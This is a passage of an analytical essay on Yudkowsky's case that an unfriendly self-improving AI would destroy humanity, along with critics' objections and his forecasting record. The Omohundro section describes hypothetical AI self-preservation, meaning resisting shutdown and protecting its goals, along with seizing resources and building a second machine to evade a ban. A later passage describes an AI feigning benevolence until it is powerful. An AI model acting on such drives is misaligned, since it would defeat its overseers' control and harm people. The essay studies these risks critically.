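3. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI that is indifferent to people would take resources they need to live.
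4. An AI's ability will probably rise suddenly at some point, and its builders will then be unable to correct its goals.
5. Builders will not give an AI goals that remain safe at that level unless they understand beforehand how to do it, and good behaviour from a weak AI does not show that they understand.

Conclusion: if people without this understanding build an AI that can improve itself, it will probably destroy humanity, whatever they intended.

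The conclusion is qualified with "by default" because Yudkowsky thought people could learn to build a friendly AI. He argued that calling the task impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. He also expected a friendly AI to help with most other threats to humanity, which is why his paper's title mentions a positive factor as well as a negative one.

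### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky's argument begins with how complex adaptations evolve. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each of them, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so natural selection rarely has a chance to favour the adaptation. A complex adaptation can therefore only evolve step by step, with each new gene relying on others that nearly everyone already has. As a result, members of a species share their complex machinery and differ in details. People everywhere feel anger, fear and joy. They can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place because they are built the same way.

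Predicting another mind by imagining oneself in its place fails when that mind is built differently. Yudkowsky's example is the cover of an old science-fiction magazine, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would. The artist might reply that an advanced alien would realize that soft skin is nicer than shell and change its own tastes to match. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want that change. Yudkowsky himself had made much the same argument in 1996, when he claimed that a superintelligence would question its goals until it arrived at moral ones.

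He also cites an experiment published in 1996 by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being in one place that did one thing after another. A separate group read the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's place, and made the same mistake less often, though still frequently. This is good evidence that people imagine an AI as human-like even when they believe otherwise, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would actually be like.

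Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and the rest of the map contains nothing familiar. Two AI designs, he writes, might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia", because people and petunias inherited some of the same molecular machinery, while two programs need not share any. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his blog posts, he calls "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" a trick question, because AIs do not form a natural class as humans do. He applies this to pessimists too, treating "AIs will attack humanity" as no less careless a prediction than "AIs will cure cancer".

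The map of possible minds is an illustration, and nobody has measured the space. The size of the space refutes the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, but it does not show how often real builders would produce an unkind one, because builders do not pick designs at random. Most possible arrangements of steel would collapse under a lorry, yet bridges generally stand. Yudkowsky himself points out that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly, but chips multiply reliably because engineers keep to designs they can analyse. The vastness of the space is therefore dangerous only to builders who do not understand what they are selecting.

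The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope disputes the premise more directly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope expects real AI systems to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, as humans do, and thinks they differ from one another mainly in their training data. If so, the range of possible minds is a poor guide to the minds people will build. But that corner need not be the one humans occupy, and reassurance would require evidence that AI systems resemble humans in what they pursue as well as in how they talk.

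### The gap that matters

A mind with strange goals is a minor problem if it is weak. Many people doubt that intelligence alone could make a machine powerful. Yudkowsky attributes this doubt to their thinking of intelligence as what separates Einstein from the village idiot. They then imagine a superintelligence as an exceptionally brilliant professor, so it seems sensible to object that professors do not run the world, or that cleverness is no match for a gun.

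Yudkowsky replies that this leaves out everything humans have in common. Intelligence tests measure differences among people, all of whom are vastly more intelligent than lizards. A successful chief executive's charm also comes from the brain, and a chimpanzee could not run a company. Guns exist because humans invented them. Someone observing the first humans would have seen soft animals with poor teeth and claws and had no reason to expect tanks. On his scale from amoeba to human, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits in a small dot.

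An AI that climbed this scale of intelligence steadily would seem stupid for a long time, while it passed the levels of mice and chimpanzees, and might then go from below the dullest person to above Einstein in about a month. Yudkowsky did not think this exact story plausible, since he did not expect the climb to be steady. The story also assumes that abilities rise together. A machine could be far above Einstein at one task and below a child at another, so a single position on the scale would not describe it.

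In this part of the case, Yudkowsky corrects a word and then draws an analogy with human evolution. The analogy establishes that a difference in intelligence can produce an enormous difference in power. It is less informative about a single machine, because humans took tens of thousands of years to get from caves to cities, working in large groups that passed on what they learned.

Yudkowsky made a separate argument about speed, based on physics. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. No physical law prevents a machine from thinking a million times faster than a brain, which would let it do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. At first it would have to act through slow human hands, so he expected it to look for quicker tools. He sketched a route to molecular nanotechnology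 that would take about a week, using couriers and simple protein machinery, but said it was only something he had thought of.

Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that the AI would have unlimited power, and he considered a design faulty if it would hurt people under that assumption. This is a sensible way to test a design, much like calculating whether a bridge would survive an absurdly heavy load, but it isn't evidence that an AI will have unlimited power.

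### From "can use" to "will use"

Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI would do something just because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not mean the future will be full of them. He called this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. People commit it when they argue against building a powerful AI solely because it could wipe out humanity, or for building one solely because it could save millions of lives.

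The missing premise concerns the AI's target, meaning the outcomes towards which it steers the world. Yudkowsky compares predicting what a superintelligence will do with being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict the destination. People who knew a superintelligence's target could likewise know how the world would end up, even if they could not foresee its moves.

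Suppose the target has nothing to do with people. Yudkowsky writes that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are made of atoms it "can use for something else". This is the best-known line in the chapter, but it is incomplete by his own standard, because it describes only what the AI could do and his argument also requires a reason to think the AI would do it.

Yudkowsky's reason came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improvement pushes systems towards a single architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design, whatever their goals, would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives.

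Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained them with a robot whose only goal is to play winning chess:

- It would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm wins more games from then on.
- It would protect its goal, for the same reason as the AI that resisted painting cars red: a future self that played draughts would win fewer games of chess.
- It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins nothing.
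- It would try to get more computers, energy and time, because these help it play better, and chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

He concluded that the robot would act like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Nobody would have to program this behavior, and the robot would not have to fear death. The behavior is difficult to prevent because a capable system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve. If its makers forbade it to change its own code, it could build a second machine to do the forbidden calculations.

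The list is based on economic theory. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay 10 dollars for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Chicago, it pays to go to New York, then Memphis, then back to Chicago, losing 30 dollars. A system that examines its own design has a reason to remove such loops from its preferences. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that cannot lose in this way behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

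The theorem alone does not produce the drives, since it places no limit on what the agent values, and an agent could consistently prefer to sit still. The drives follow only if the agent values something in the world that more time and resources would help to bring about. In Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro mentions exceptions such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but dismisses them as irrelevant to most real systems. In the talk he described three unusual situations in which an AI would want to change its goals. In one, which came from Carl Shulman, an agent might make itself value revenge and let its rivals see this, to deter them from attacking.

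Omohundro's argument has premises that a critic can deny one at a time. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later review of forecasts about AI, classes it as philosophical argument combined with expert judgement. Omohundro had no experiment to report. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches board positions and has no representation of its plug, so it cannot resist someone who pulls it out. That is correct about Deep Blue, but Omohundro was describing systems that predict the effects of their actions in the world, and the space such a system searches includes its plug. The objection limits his claim to systems of that kind but does not refute it. How strongly the drives apply also depends on the goal.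 A system with the goal "win as many games as possible" always has reason to gather more resources, while one with the goal "finish this game by noon" has very little.

Omohundro's claim about nearly all advanced AIs is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning against such generalisations, because Omohundro generalises only about means. Someone who has no idea what a stranger plans to buy can still expect the stranger to find money useful. By 2010 the Singularity Institute was citing Omohundro for this point about means. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human survival requires scarce resources, and that a superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some other purpose.

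*But why would the AI kill us?*, a later defense of the argument, says that a truly indifferent AI would have a reason to kill people rather than leave them alone, because the biosphere contains a lot of energy. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that cared about people even slightly could leave them the planet and give up almost nothing. The argument therefore works only if the AI gives people no weight at all, or values them in some way that they would find horrible.

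### The nuclear pile and the sum in *k*

Slow progress in AI had convinced many people that a self-improving AI would also improve slowly. To show why this might be wrong, Yudkowsky used the example of the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split is called *k*. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

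The physicists stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. A crew finished layer 57 at night, with cadmium-covered rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next day the team pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing, which it did.

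Yudkowsky gives two values of *k*, 0.9994 and 1.0006, to show how small the decisive difference was. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That is fourteen doublings, or a factor of 16,384, which agrees with the supplement's "around 16,000".

The same arithmetic applies to an AI if each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible on average. One improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. The total is

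S = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Everything after the first term is *k* times the whole series, so S = 1 + *k*S, which gives S = 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1.

| *k* | Total improvements, counting the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,667 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Researchers could raise *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 and see a useful gain. A later change hundreds of times smaller could take it past 1, and their experience would not have prepared them for the result. Yudkowsky concluded that a sudden effect does not need a sudden cause, since the physicists had added material steadily. He also concluded that they could not have inferred how quickly the pile would react from the years it took to build.

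Some self-improvement never compounds. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky discusses using a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, to speed up its own code. The compiler becomes faster once, and running it on itself again changes nothing. He likens this to buying a single bond. By contrast, an investor who reinvests 80 per cent of the interest in bonds paying 5 per cent has an income that grows without limit.

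However, it grows by only about 4 per cent a year, so the investor's money takes roughly 17 years to double. An unlimited process can be slow. At *k* = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Fermi's pile completed them in two minutes, or about a tenth of a second per round. If each round of AI research took a day, doubling would take more than three years at the same *k*. Yudkowsky expected the rounds to be fast because transistors are much faster than neurons, though a round that includes building hardware or running long experiments would not speed up in proportion.

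*k* may also change. If it starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out, the process grows quickly at first and then stops after about 27 improvements in all. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of outcomes, from an explosion, through progress that is faster by some multiple, to gains that soon shrink to nothing.

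The sum is exact, but applying it to AI is an analogy. Fermi could calculate *k* for his pile, whereas Yudkowsky had no estimate of *k* for an AI or of how long a round would take. The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible and that slow progress beforehand is not evidence against one.

He gave two further reasons to expect jumps. Fairly steady natural selection produced human brains about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, yet the practical difference is immense. He also imagined a promising prototype that attracts $100 million of investment, which buys a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted the AI would become anything like a thousand times more intelligent, but said nobody could calculate the actual gain. Economists and others who rejected sudden takeoff, especially Robin Hanson, questioned all of these comparisons.

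### Why safety had to come first

If an AI's abilities can increase suddenly, there may be no period when it is capable enough for researchers to study the danger but still weak enough for them to correct. Yudkowsky therefore called it "misguided or downright suicidal" to say that friendly AI can wait until there is an AI. He expected little warning, and he thought the necessary mathematics would take years to develop. He also did not think developers could add friendliness to a finished design as a module.

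Yudkowsky still assumed, as in 2001, that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so he ruled out methods that depend on monitoring or rewriting it against its will, or on controlling a button that rewards it. "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security," he wrote. He welcomed other precautions, but thought it was indispensable to build an AI that did not want to do harm.

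Programmers would want to check this by testing the AI while it was weak. Yudkowsky explained his distrust of such tests with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. They had kept back another 100 photographs, and the network classified every one correctly. When the Pentagon tried it, however, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers had followed the usual testing procedure, but it missed the problem because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

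An AI's early behaviour could be misleading in the same way. While it is weak, doing what people want may be its only way to get their approval. Once it is strong, it may find other ways to produce whatever its programmers taught it to recognise as approval, such as the tiny smiling faces in Yudkowsky's example against Hibbard. It would have gained options that nobody could test earlier, without changing its goal or deceiving anyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues later added a worse possibility, in which an AI with harmful goals pretends to be benevolent until it is powerful, because its makers would destroy it if it showed those goals sooner.

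Yudkowsky objected to the AI techniques then in use. Neural networks are opaque, so a user cannot see why one makes a decision. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, may produce code that does what the programmer asked but also does other things. He feared that researchers would spend decades perfecting such methods and end up with powerful AI that nobody could make friendly without starting again. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, as he feared, but their opacity alone does not establish his conclusion that such systems cannot be made friendly.

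Yudkowsky hoped for a method closer to the one engineers use to verify computer chips. A chip with 155 million transistors is too complex to check by eye, so engineers guide a program that constructs a formal proof, and a simpler program checks each step. A correct proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a correct proof of ten. An AI that rewrites itself would need this reliability. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention a million code changes in a row. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk per change were one in a billion, that chance would be 99.9 per cent.

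Yudkowsky thought that an AI would be willing to preserve its goal. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder because he does not want people to die, and an AI that valued people would refuse a similar change to its code for the same reason. This is the drive to protect goals that Omohundro described, and it makes a friendly AI more stable but a badly designed one harder to repair.

A proof can show that an AI will keep its goal, but not that the goal is good. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its builders think, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. He imagined a nineteenth-century idealist who programs an AI to bring about communism because he believes it will make people happy. The AI might learn that people were miserable and still pursue communism, because its programmer had made communism its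 fixed goal and left out happiness.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to Fermi's reactor in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they put the gap between a working reactor and an explosion at about 0.65 per cent in *k*. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor come out late, and these keep the reaction slow enough to control. If *k* is high enough for the reaction to grow without them, it runs away too quickly for anyone to respond. Fermi knew this and kept *k* well below that level. The pile had no containment building and stood under a university sports stand, so it was his understanding that kept Chicago safe.

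The history also lends some support to people who want to learn from weak systems. Fermi's team used measurements of smaller piles to predict how the large one would behave. Their tests were useful because they had a theory that connected small piles to large ones, and Yudkowsky's objection to testing an AI is that no such theory exists for AI. Even a good theory can miss something. In the supplement's example, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was three times as powerful as its designers expected because they thought one form of lithium would not react.

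### From possible to likely

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could jump by any amount. The assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building an AI they do not understand, and he thought large jumps were probable in the real world. The first two are reasons to prepare for a jump, and only the third concerns whether one will happen. Later in the chapter he wrote that sharp jumps are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He introduced this as his current opinion, not as the result of a calculation from a confirmed theory, so the step from possible to likely is a personal judgement, informed by Fermi's atomic pile and by human evolution.

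Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about goals. Harmful goals may greatly outnumber good ones, but the chance that a given team gives its AI a harmful one depends on how the team chooses. To judge that chance, he relied on his view that nobody yet knew how to reliably give an AI a good goal, and on what he had seen of AI researchers' attitudes. His view was reasonable in 2006, when hardly anyone was working on the problem, but it could become false if enough people did.

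The five premises also have to be true together. In the same chapter Yudkowsky warns that every detail added to a story makes the story less probable. If the premises were independent, each would need a probability of about 87 per cent for all five to be more likely true than not. They are not independent, and disaster could come by a route that does not need all five, so the probability of catastrophe could be higher than the product of their probabilities. But someone who finds each premise only plausible does not yet have a reason to think catastrophe is probable.

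Yudkowsky thought the case for acting did not depend on settling whether AI would make a sudden jump in intelligence. After such a jump, the first superintelligence would decide what happened to everyone, so a single project had to get friendliness right on its first attempt. Without a jump, one bad AI could do only limited damage. It would be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and laws could help, for instance by making researchers publish their safety methods. He argued that people who prepare for a jump lose little if none comes, whereas plans made for slow growth fail completely if a jump happens.

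That holds only if the preparation is useful in both cases. Proofs about an AI that rewrites its own code may not help much with a neural network that a company improves over many years. And if there would have been time to proceed more carefully, a small group racing to build the first superintelligence adds to the danger.

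## Why Yudkowsky held that AI researchers underrate the danger

Yudkowsky's argument left him with something to explain. If a self-improving AI would probably destroy humanity by default, the people trying to build one should have been the most worried of all, and most of them did not seem worried. Between 2006 and 2008 he took this up in two book chapters and a run of blog posts, making five claims that are easy to run together:

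- The technical literature contained almost no discussion of the danger.
- People find it too easy to believe that they understand AI.
- They expect a machine to think like a person, without noticing that they do.
- Researchers lose standing if they admit that they are not ready to write code.
- Destroying the world by their own mistake feels less real to them than losing to a rival.

Anyone can use a library to check the claim about the literature. The other four claims are about how people think and what their colleagues reward, so they need a different kind of evidence.

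### A thin literature and a deceptive subject

In the August 2006 draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he cited little on his main topic because, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite as of January 2006. He knew what had appeared outside the technical journals, since in the same draft he quoted Vinge's 1993 essay with approval and thanked Bostrom, Hanson, Hibbard and Goertzel for comments, all of whom had debated superintelligence for years. So he must have meant technical analysis of how an AI might cause a catastrophe, and there was very little of that. The gap meant that nobody in the field had published an answer to him, but it was weak evidence of what researchers believed.

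Yudkowsky regarded false confidence as the greatest danger. The AI field had a reputation for making huge promises and breaking them, which most observers attributed to the difficulty of the problem. Yudkowsky thought difficulty alone did not explain this, since building a star out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers have never promised to do it. He compared early enthusiasts for neural networks to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but could not explain why a given series of steps should turn lead into it. He feared that researchers would eventually succeed by accumulating techniques that worked, and would then be as vaguely confident that their machine was friendly as their predecessors had been that theirs was intelligent. He wrote that not knowing how to make an AI friendly would do no harm as long as the builders recognized their ignorance.

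The failed promises are good evidence that AI researchers could be overconfident. But those earlier researchers were overconfident about how soon machines would become capable. Many of their successors learned to distrust any talk of thinking machines, including warnings about dangerous ones. A researcher who ignored superintelligence in 2006 may have been trying not to repeat their mistake.

### The psychology of judging a catastrophe

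In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a companion chapter in the same book, Yudkowsky (2008) reviews experiments on errors of judgement and considers what they imply for people who assess threats to humanity. He says little about AI researchers in particular, though several of the findings could apply to them.

One reason is that a general liking for a technology colours people's judgements about it. When psychologists gave people information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem more beneficial, those people also judged it less risky, although none of the information was about risk. Yudkowsky recognised this in himself. He had once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it had given him "not the least anxiety", while he worried about engineered viruses. After working through the problems in detail, he ranked the benefits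 much as before but worried more about AI than about engineered viruses.

In another experiment, smoke began to seep into a room where people were sitting. A person alone left to report it 75 per cent of the time. With three people in the room, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10 per cent of the time. People in doubt look around to see whether others are alarmed, while trying to look calm themselves. Yudkowsky offered this as part of the answer to people who ask why so few are doing anything about a threat to humanity if it is real. An AI researcher surrounded by unworried colleagues could be misled in the same way.

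Experts can also underrate a danger. Fermi, whose calculations later kept the Chicago reactor under control, answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Leo Szilard told him that a chain reaction might be used in a bomb. He thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.

Many of these findings could explain exaggerated fear equally well. Films about murderous robots make an AI catastrophe easy to picture, and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were history. People also find a detailed story, such as one about a machine that escapes and orders proteins by post, more believable than a vague one. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about human extinction.

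### Expecting a machine to think like a person

The experiment on ideas of God and of a superintelligent computer more directly supports his claim that people unknowingly imagine an AI as human. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, played short stories to students, most of whom professed belief in a God without human limits. In one story, a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon pushes a rock aside and frees him. The students then had about two seconds to say whether each of a series of statements had been in the story. One statement, which had not been in the story, was that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. A listener who pictures God attending to one thing at a time would tend to remember it as part of the story.

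The students were right about ordinary facts in the stories 86.2 per cent of the time, but right about God only 38.8 per cent of the time. Another 15 students heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer of the year 4093 made of microscopic disks covering the whole Earth. They heard its description twice and passed a quiz on it with only one mistake among them. Even so, they were right about Uncomp only 49.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for ordinary facts. Some remembered it moving from place to place, although they had just answered correctly that it could not move.

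The result for God has held up reasonably well. In a later review, Heiphetz and Lane (2016) also found that adults distinguish divine minds from human ones much less in their implicit responses than in their stated beliefs. The computer result is weaker because the Uncomp group, unlike the God group, did no worse than guessing, which would produce about 50 per cent. Barrett and Keil themselves wrote that Uncomp was not a proper substitute for God, and suggested that the idea may have been too new and complicated to apply quickly.

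The wording of the stories may also have misled the listeners. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, points to the sentence that begins "Though God was answering another prayer". The word "though" makes sense only if being busy elsewhere would normally delay the rescue, so a competent reader infers that God has to finish one job before starting the next. Westh proposes repeating the experiment with such cues removed.

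In a follow-up, Barrett and Keil gave students the printed stories, unlimited time, and written descriptions of three invented beings with God-like powers. The human-like errors almost vanished. Adjusted for mistakes about ordinary facts, accuracy was 92.5 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent for Uncomp. An engineer working from a specification is in much the same position as these students, while someone chatting about what a superintelligence might do is closer to the students who had two seconds. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a review of research on when people attribute human traits to other things, lists a person's knowledge of the thing as one of the three main influences. This is a further reason not to assume that AI specialists err as much as students from various subjects.

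The largest gap is between what the experiment measured and what worried Yudkowsky. The statements tested whether listeners gave Uncomp a location, a limited attention span and limited senses. Yudkowsky worried that researchers would expect an AI to have human motives, and the experiment provides no evidence about that because the students were told that Uncomp had programs for ethics and emotions.

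### Who tries to build general intelligence, and what it costs to stop

Yudkowsky also thought that the field rewarded the wrong behaviour. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described two respectable positions for someone interested in artificial general intelligence. They could claim to know how to build it and start writing code, or at least ask for money to start. Or they could admit that they did not know how and work on a narrow problem. There was no accepted place for someone who intended to build it but was still working out how. Saying "I'm not ready to write code" made a person's status "drop like a depleted uranium balloon". He drew mainly on his own experience. Before 2002 he had avoided saying it, partly because he feared what others would think and partly because he had absorbed the same attitude.

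He challenged readers to name anyone else who took this third position. Goertzel replied in the comments that this was usually called theoretical AI research and that a fair share of academics did it. Yudkowsky answered that those theorists no longer expected to build a general AI. That may have been true, but it narrows his claim a good deal. University theorists could go for years without writing code and lose nothing, so the penalty would fall on a small group of would-be builders, some of whom had promised investors a return within five years.

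Two days earlier, in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky had described the people in that group. At one of the first conferences on general AI, he had lunch with the head of a funded project inside a large corporation, who had better credentials and much more computing power than he did. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, he learned that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky doubted that someone who rejected the accepted account of how natural intelligence arose could be expert enough to build an artificial one. He was more struck that nobody had to pass any test before starting such a project.

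Yudkowsky attributed AI researchers' underrating of the danger to who chose to enter the field. In the early days, he argued, someone as able as AI founder John McCarthy would attempt general intelligence because nobody knew how difficult it was. By 2008, someone as able as Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, knew what he could not do and built a career in mainstream AI. The people still announcing general AI projects were mostly those who had failed to see the difficulty. As an example of this mistake, Yudkowsky cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at 12 tried to write a program that would hold a conversation and obey Asimov's laws. Aaronson finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question.

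Yudkowsky feared these people as a community, though he did not think them wicked or individually dangerous. He thought they could share partial successes until they produced an AI that nobody understood, much as natural selection had produced human intelligence. He wrote that comparing himself with them when he was young had left him "way too impressed" with himself, and that he should have compared himself with Norvig instead.

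His argument about selection is plausible, but he supported it with impressions formed over lunch and from people's websites. He added that only a sufficiently able person can see the difference in ability, which makes the impressions hard for anyone else to check. He allowed for exceptions, such as Omohundro, and also limited the claim in a way that later readers often overlook. He wrote that if a breakthrough brought people of Norvig's ability into the field, nobody could predict their understanding of friendly AI from that of the people he had met. Companies that openly aim at general intelligence now employ many of the most accomplished AI researchers, so this part of his explanation no longer fits the people doing the work.

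### Fear of rivals and fear of oneself

When Yudkowsky urged builders to work on safety first, they often answered that a project with no interest in safety would then overtake them. He took this answer as a sign of which dangers felt real to them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he suggested that a researcher can easily imagine reading in a newspaper that someone else has solved the problem, and a company founder knows that the money can run out, but six billion deaths caused by their own program were not real to them in the same way. He admitted that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking" and called his reading only rather likely. He again based it on his own experience before 2002.

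The answer about rivals can be correct whatever the researcher feels. If a reckless project is about to finish, a somewhat more careful one may reduce the danger by finishing first. One commenter on the post pointed out that the reasoning is not wrong in itself but goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. Each team is tempted to count itself among the careful ones.

Shane Legg's comments support Yudkowsky on one point and count against him on another. Legg reported that most of the AI researchers he talked to about safety thought the idea was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He gave no numbers, but he knew the field as an insider and had no need to flatter Yudkowsky. He added that if somebody was going to start such a machine, he would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had not considered safety at all.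 Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, was clearly aware of the danger, yet he thought it better to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible than to wait for a proof. Yudkowsky told him that after a few years' study of the problem one learns to ignore one's rivals.

### Explaining a mistake and showing that there is one

Yudkowsky had already stated the main objection to this line of argument. In the chapter on biases, he advises anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to refute the opponent's factual errors first, and asks why the psychology would matter if there are none. AI researchers might have had all the biases he described and still been correct that the danger was small, just as a reassuring diagnosis may be right even when the patient badly wants to believe it.

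His account of researchers therefore gives no reason to think catastrophe more likely, which depends on his argument about AI itself. It does help answer the objection that experts would have noticed a real danger. If they could easily have been calm without examining the question, their calm is poor evidence of safety.

The account is also difficult to refute because it can explain away several different responses. In Yudkowsky's view, a researcher who denies the danger may be imagining a human-like machine. One who accepts the danger and keeps working does not see it as real, and one who says it is too early to worry has concluded too soon that they understand AI. His chapter on biases warned that someone who learns about biases can become a "sophisticated arguer", able to find one in any unwelcome argument, and his own explanation makes this very easy to do.

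In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky treated his own intelligence and knowledge in 2000 as roughly the upper limit for someone still rushing towards an unsafe AI. He expected anyone much abler to see the problem and stop. He said he was generalising from one case, and he based what hope he had on that generalisation. A reader objected that clever people may be more willing than he was to risk other people's lives, or may work for institutions that push them to. Legg's later career fits the reader's view better. Yudkowsky could reply that Legg had not yet understood the problem, but by that reasoning no clever person who carried on could ever count as evidence against the prediction.

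Yudkowsky had no degree and had built no AI system, yet he was telling people who had built some that they underrated the danger of their work. In the biases chapter, he describes meeting a lawyer who had invented his own theory of physics. Yudkowsky asked the lawyer whether he would advise a friend to argue his own case in court, and the lawyer fell silent. An AI researcher could have raised the same objection to Yudkowsky. He also wrote that a committee on physics disasters needs someone who understands both the physics and the study of such risks, because a specialist in biases who cannot read the equations could not check the physicists' work.

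The harshest version of this complaint came from the reader who had compared him to a man planning the Great American Novel. The reader wrote that AI researchers were not too dim to follow his ideas, and that academia was not closed to radical ones. They ignored him because his method was "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness", and because he never produced anything that anyone could evaluate. Another reader asked for a formal definition of "friendly", or a quantitative argument of any kind. (A third thought the plan for the novel sounded more sensible if a bad novel could destroy the world.)

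Yudkowsky's best answer is in his replies to others in the same discussion. He said that he had already worked out "a handful of basic problems" and had noticed that builders of general AI wanted to go ahead without understanding even those problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers". He had written no code because his past failures had raised the standard an idea had to meet before he would rely on it. He asked readers to judge him and his rivals by what they did, since anyone can sound confident or doubtful in writing.

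This answer has substance because it moves the argument from people's motives to particular technical problems. If a builder can't explain how to stop an AI from taking control of its own reward, it does not matter who pointed the problem out. But Yudkowsky did not list the problems there. For a definition of friendliness, he referred readers to his 2004 proposal, which contains no mathematics that a researcher could test, and to an unfinished draft. The reader was right that the work was too vague to evaluate as engineering, but it was specific enough to show that some simple designs would fail, which most commenters in the thread ignored.

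### His record as a forecaster

By 2022 Yudkowsky was famous for his pessimism, and many people concerned about AI gave his estimates special weight. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that they should be wary of doing so. He judged Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasting "at best fairly mixed" and thought he tended to state dramatic views with too much confidence. His examples included these:

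- Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would cause human extinction in the near term.
- He predicted that his own team would be able to build a general AI before 2010.
- He was confident that AI would advance in extreme jumps, within a single project, and without much computing power.

The first two predictions failed, and they date from before the reversal of 2002. Yudkowsky had already disowned much of what he wrote then. In 2008 he described his former claim of a 90 per cent chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, as "complete gibberish". But that year he still expected sudden, localised progress, so youth does not excuse that prediction. On computing power, he was clearly wrong about the route AI took, since the leading systems of 2026 required enormous amounts of it.

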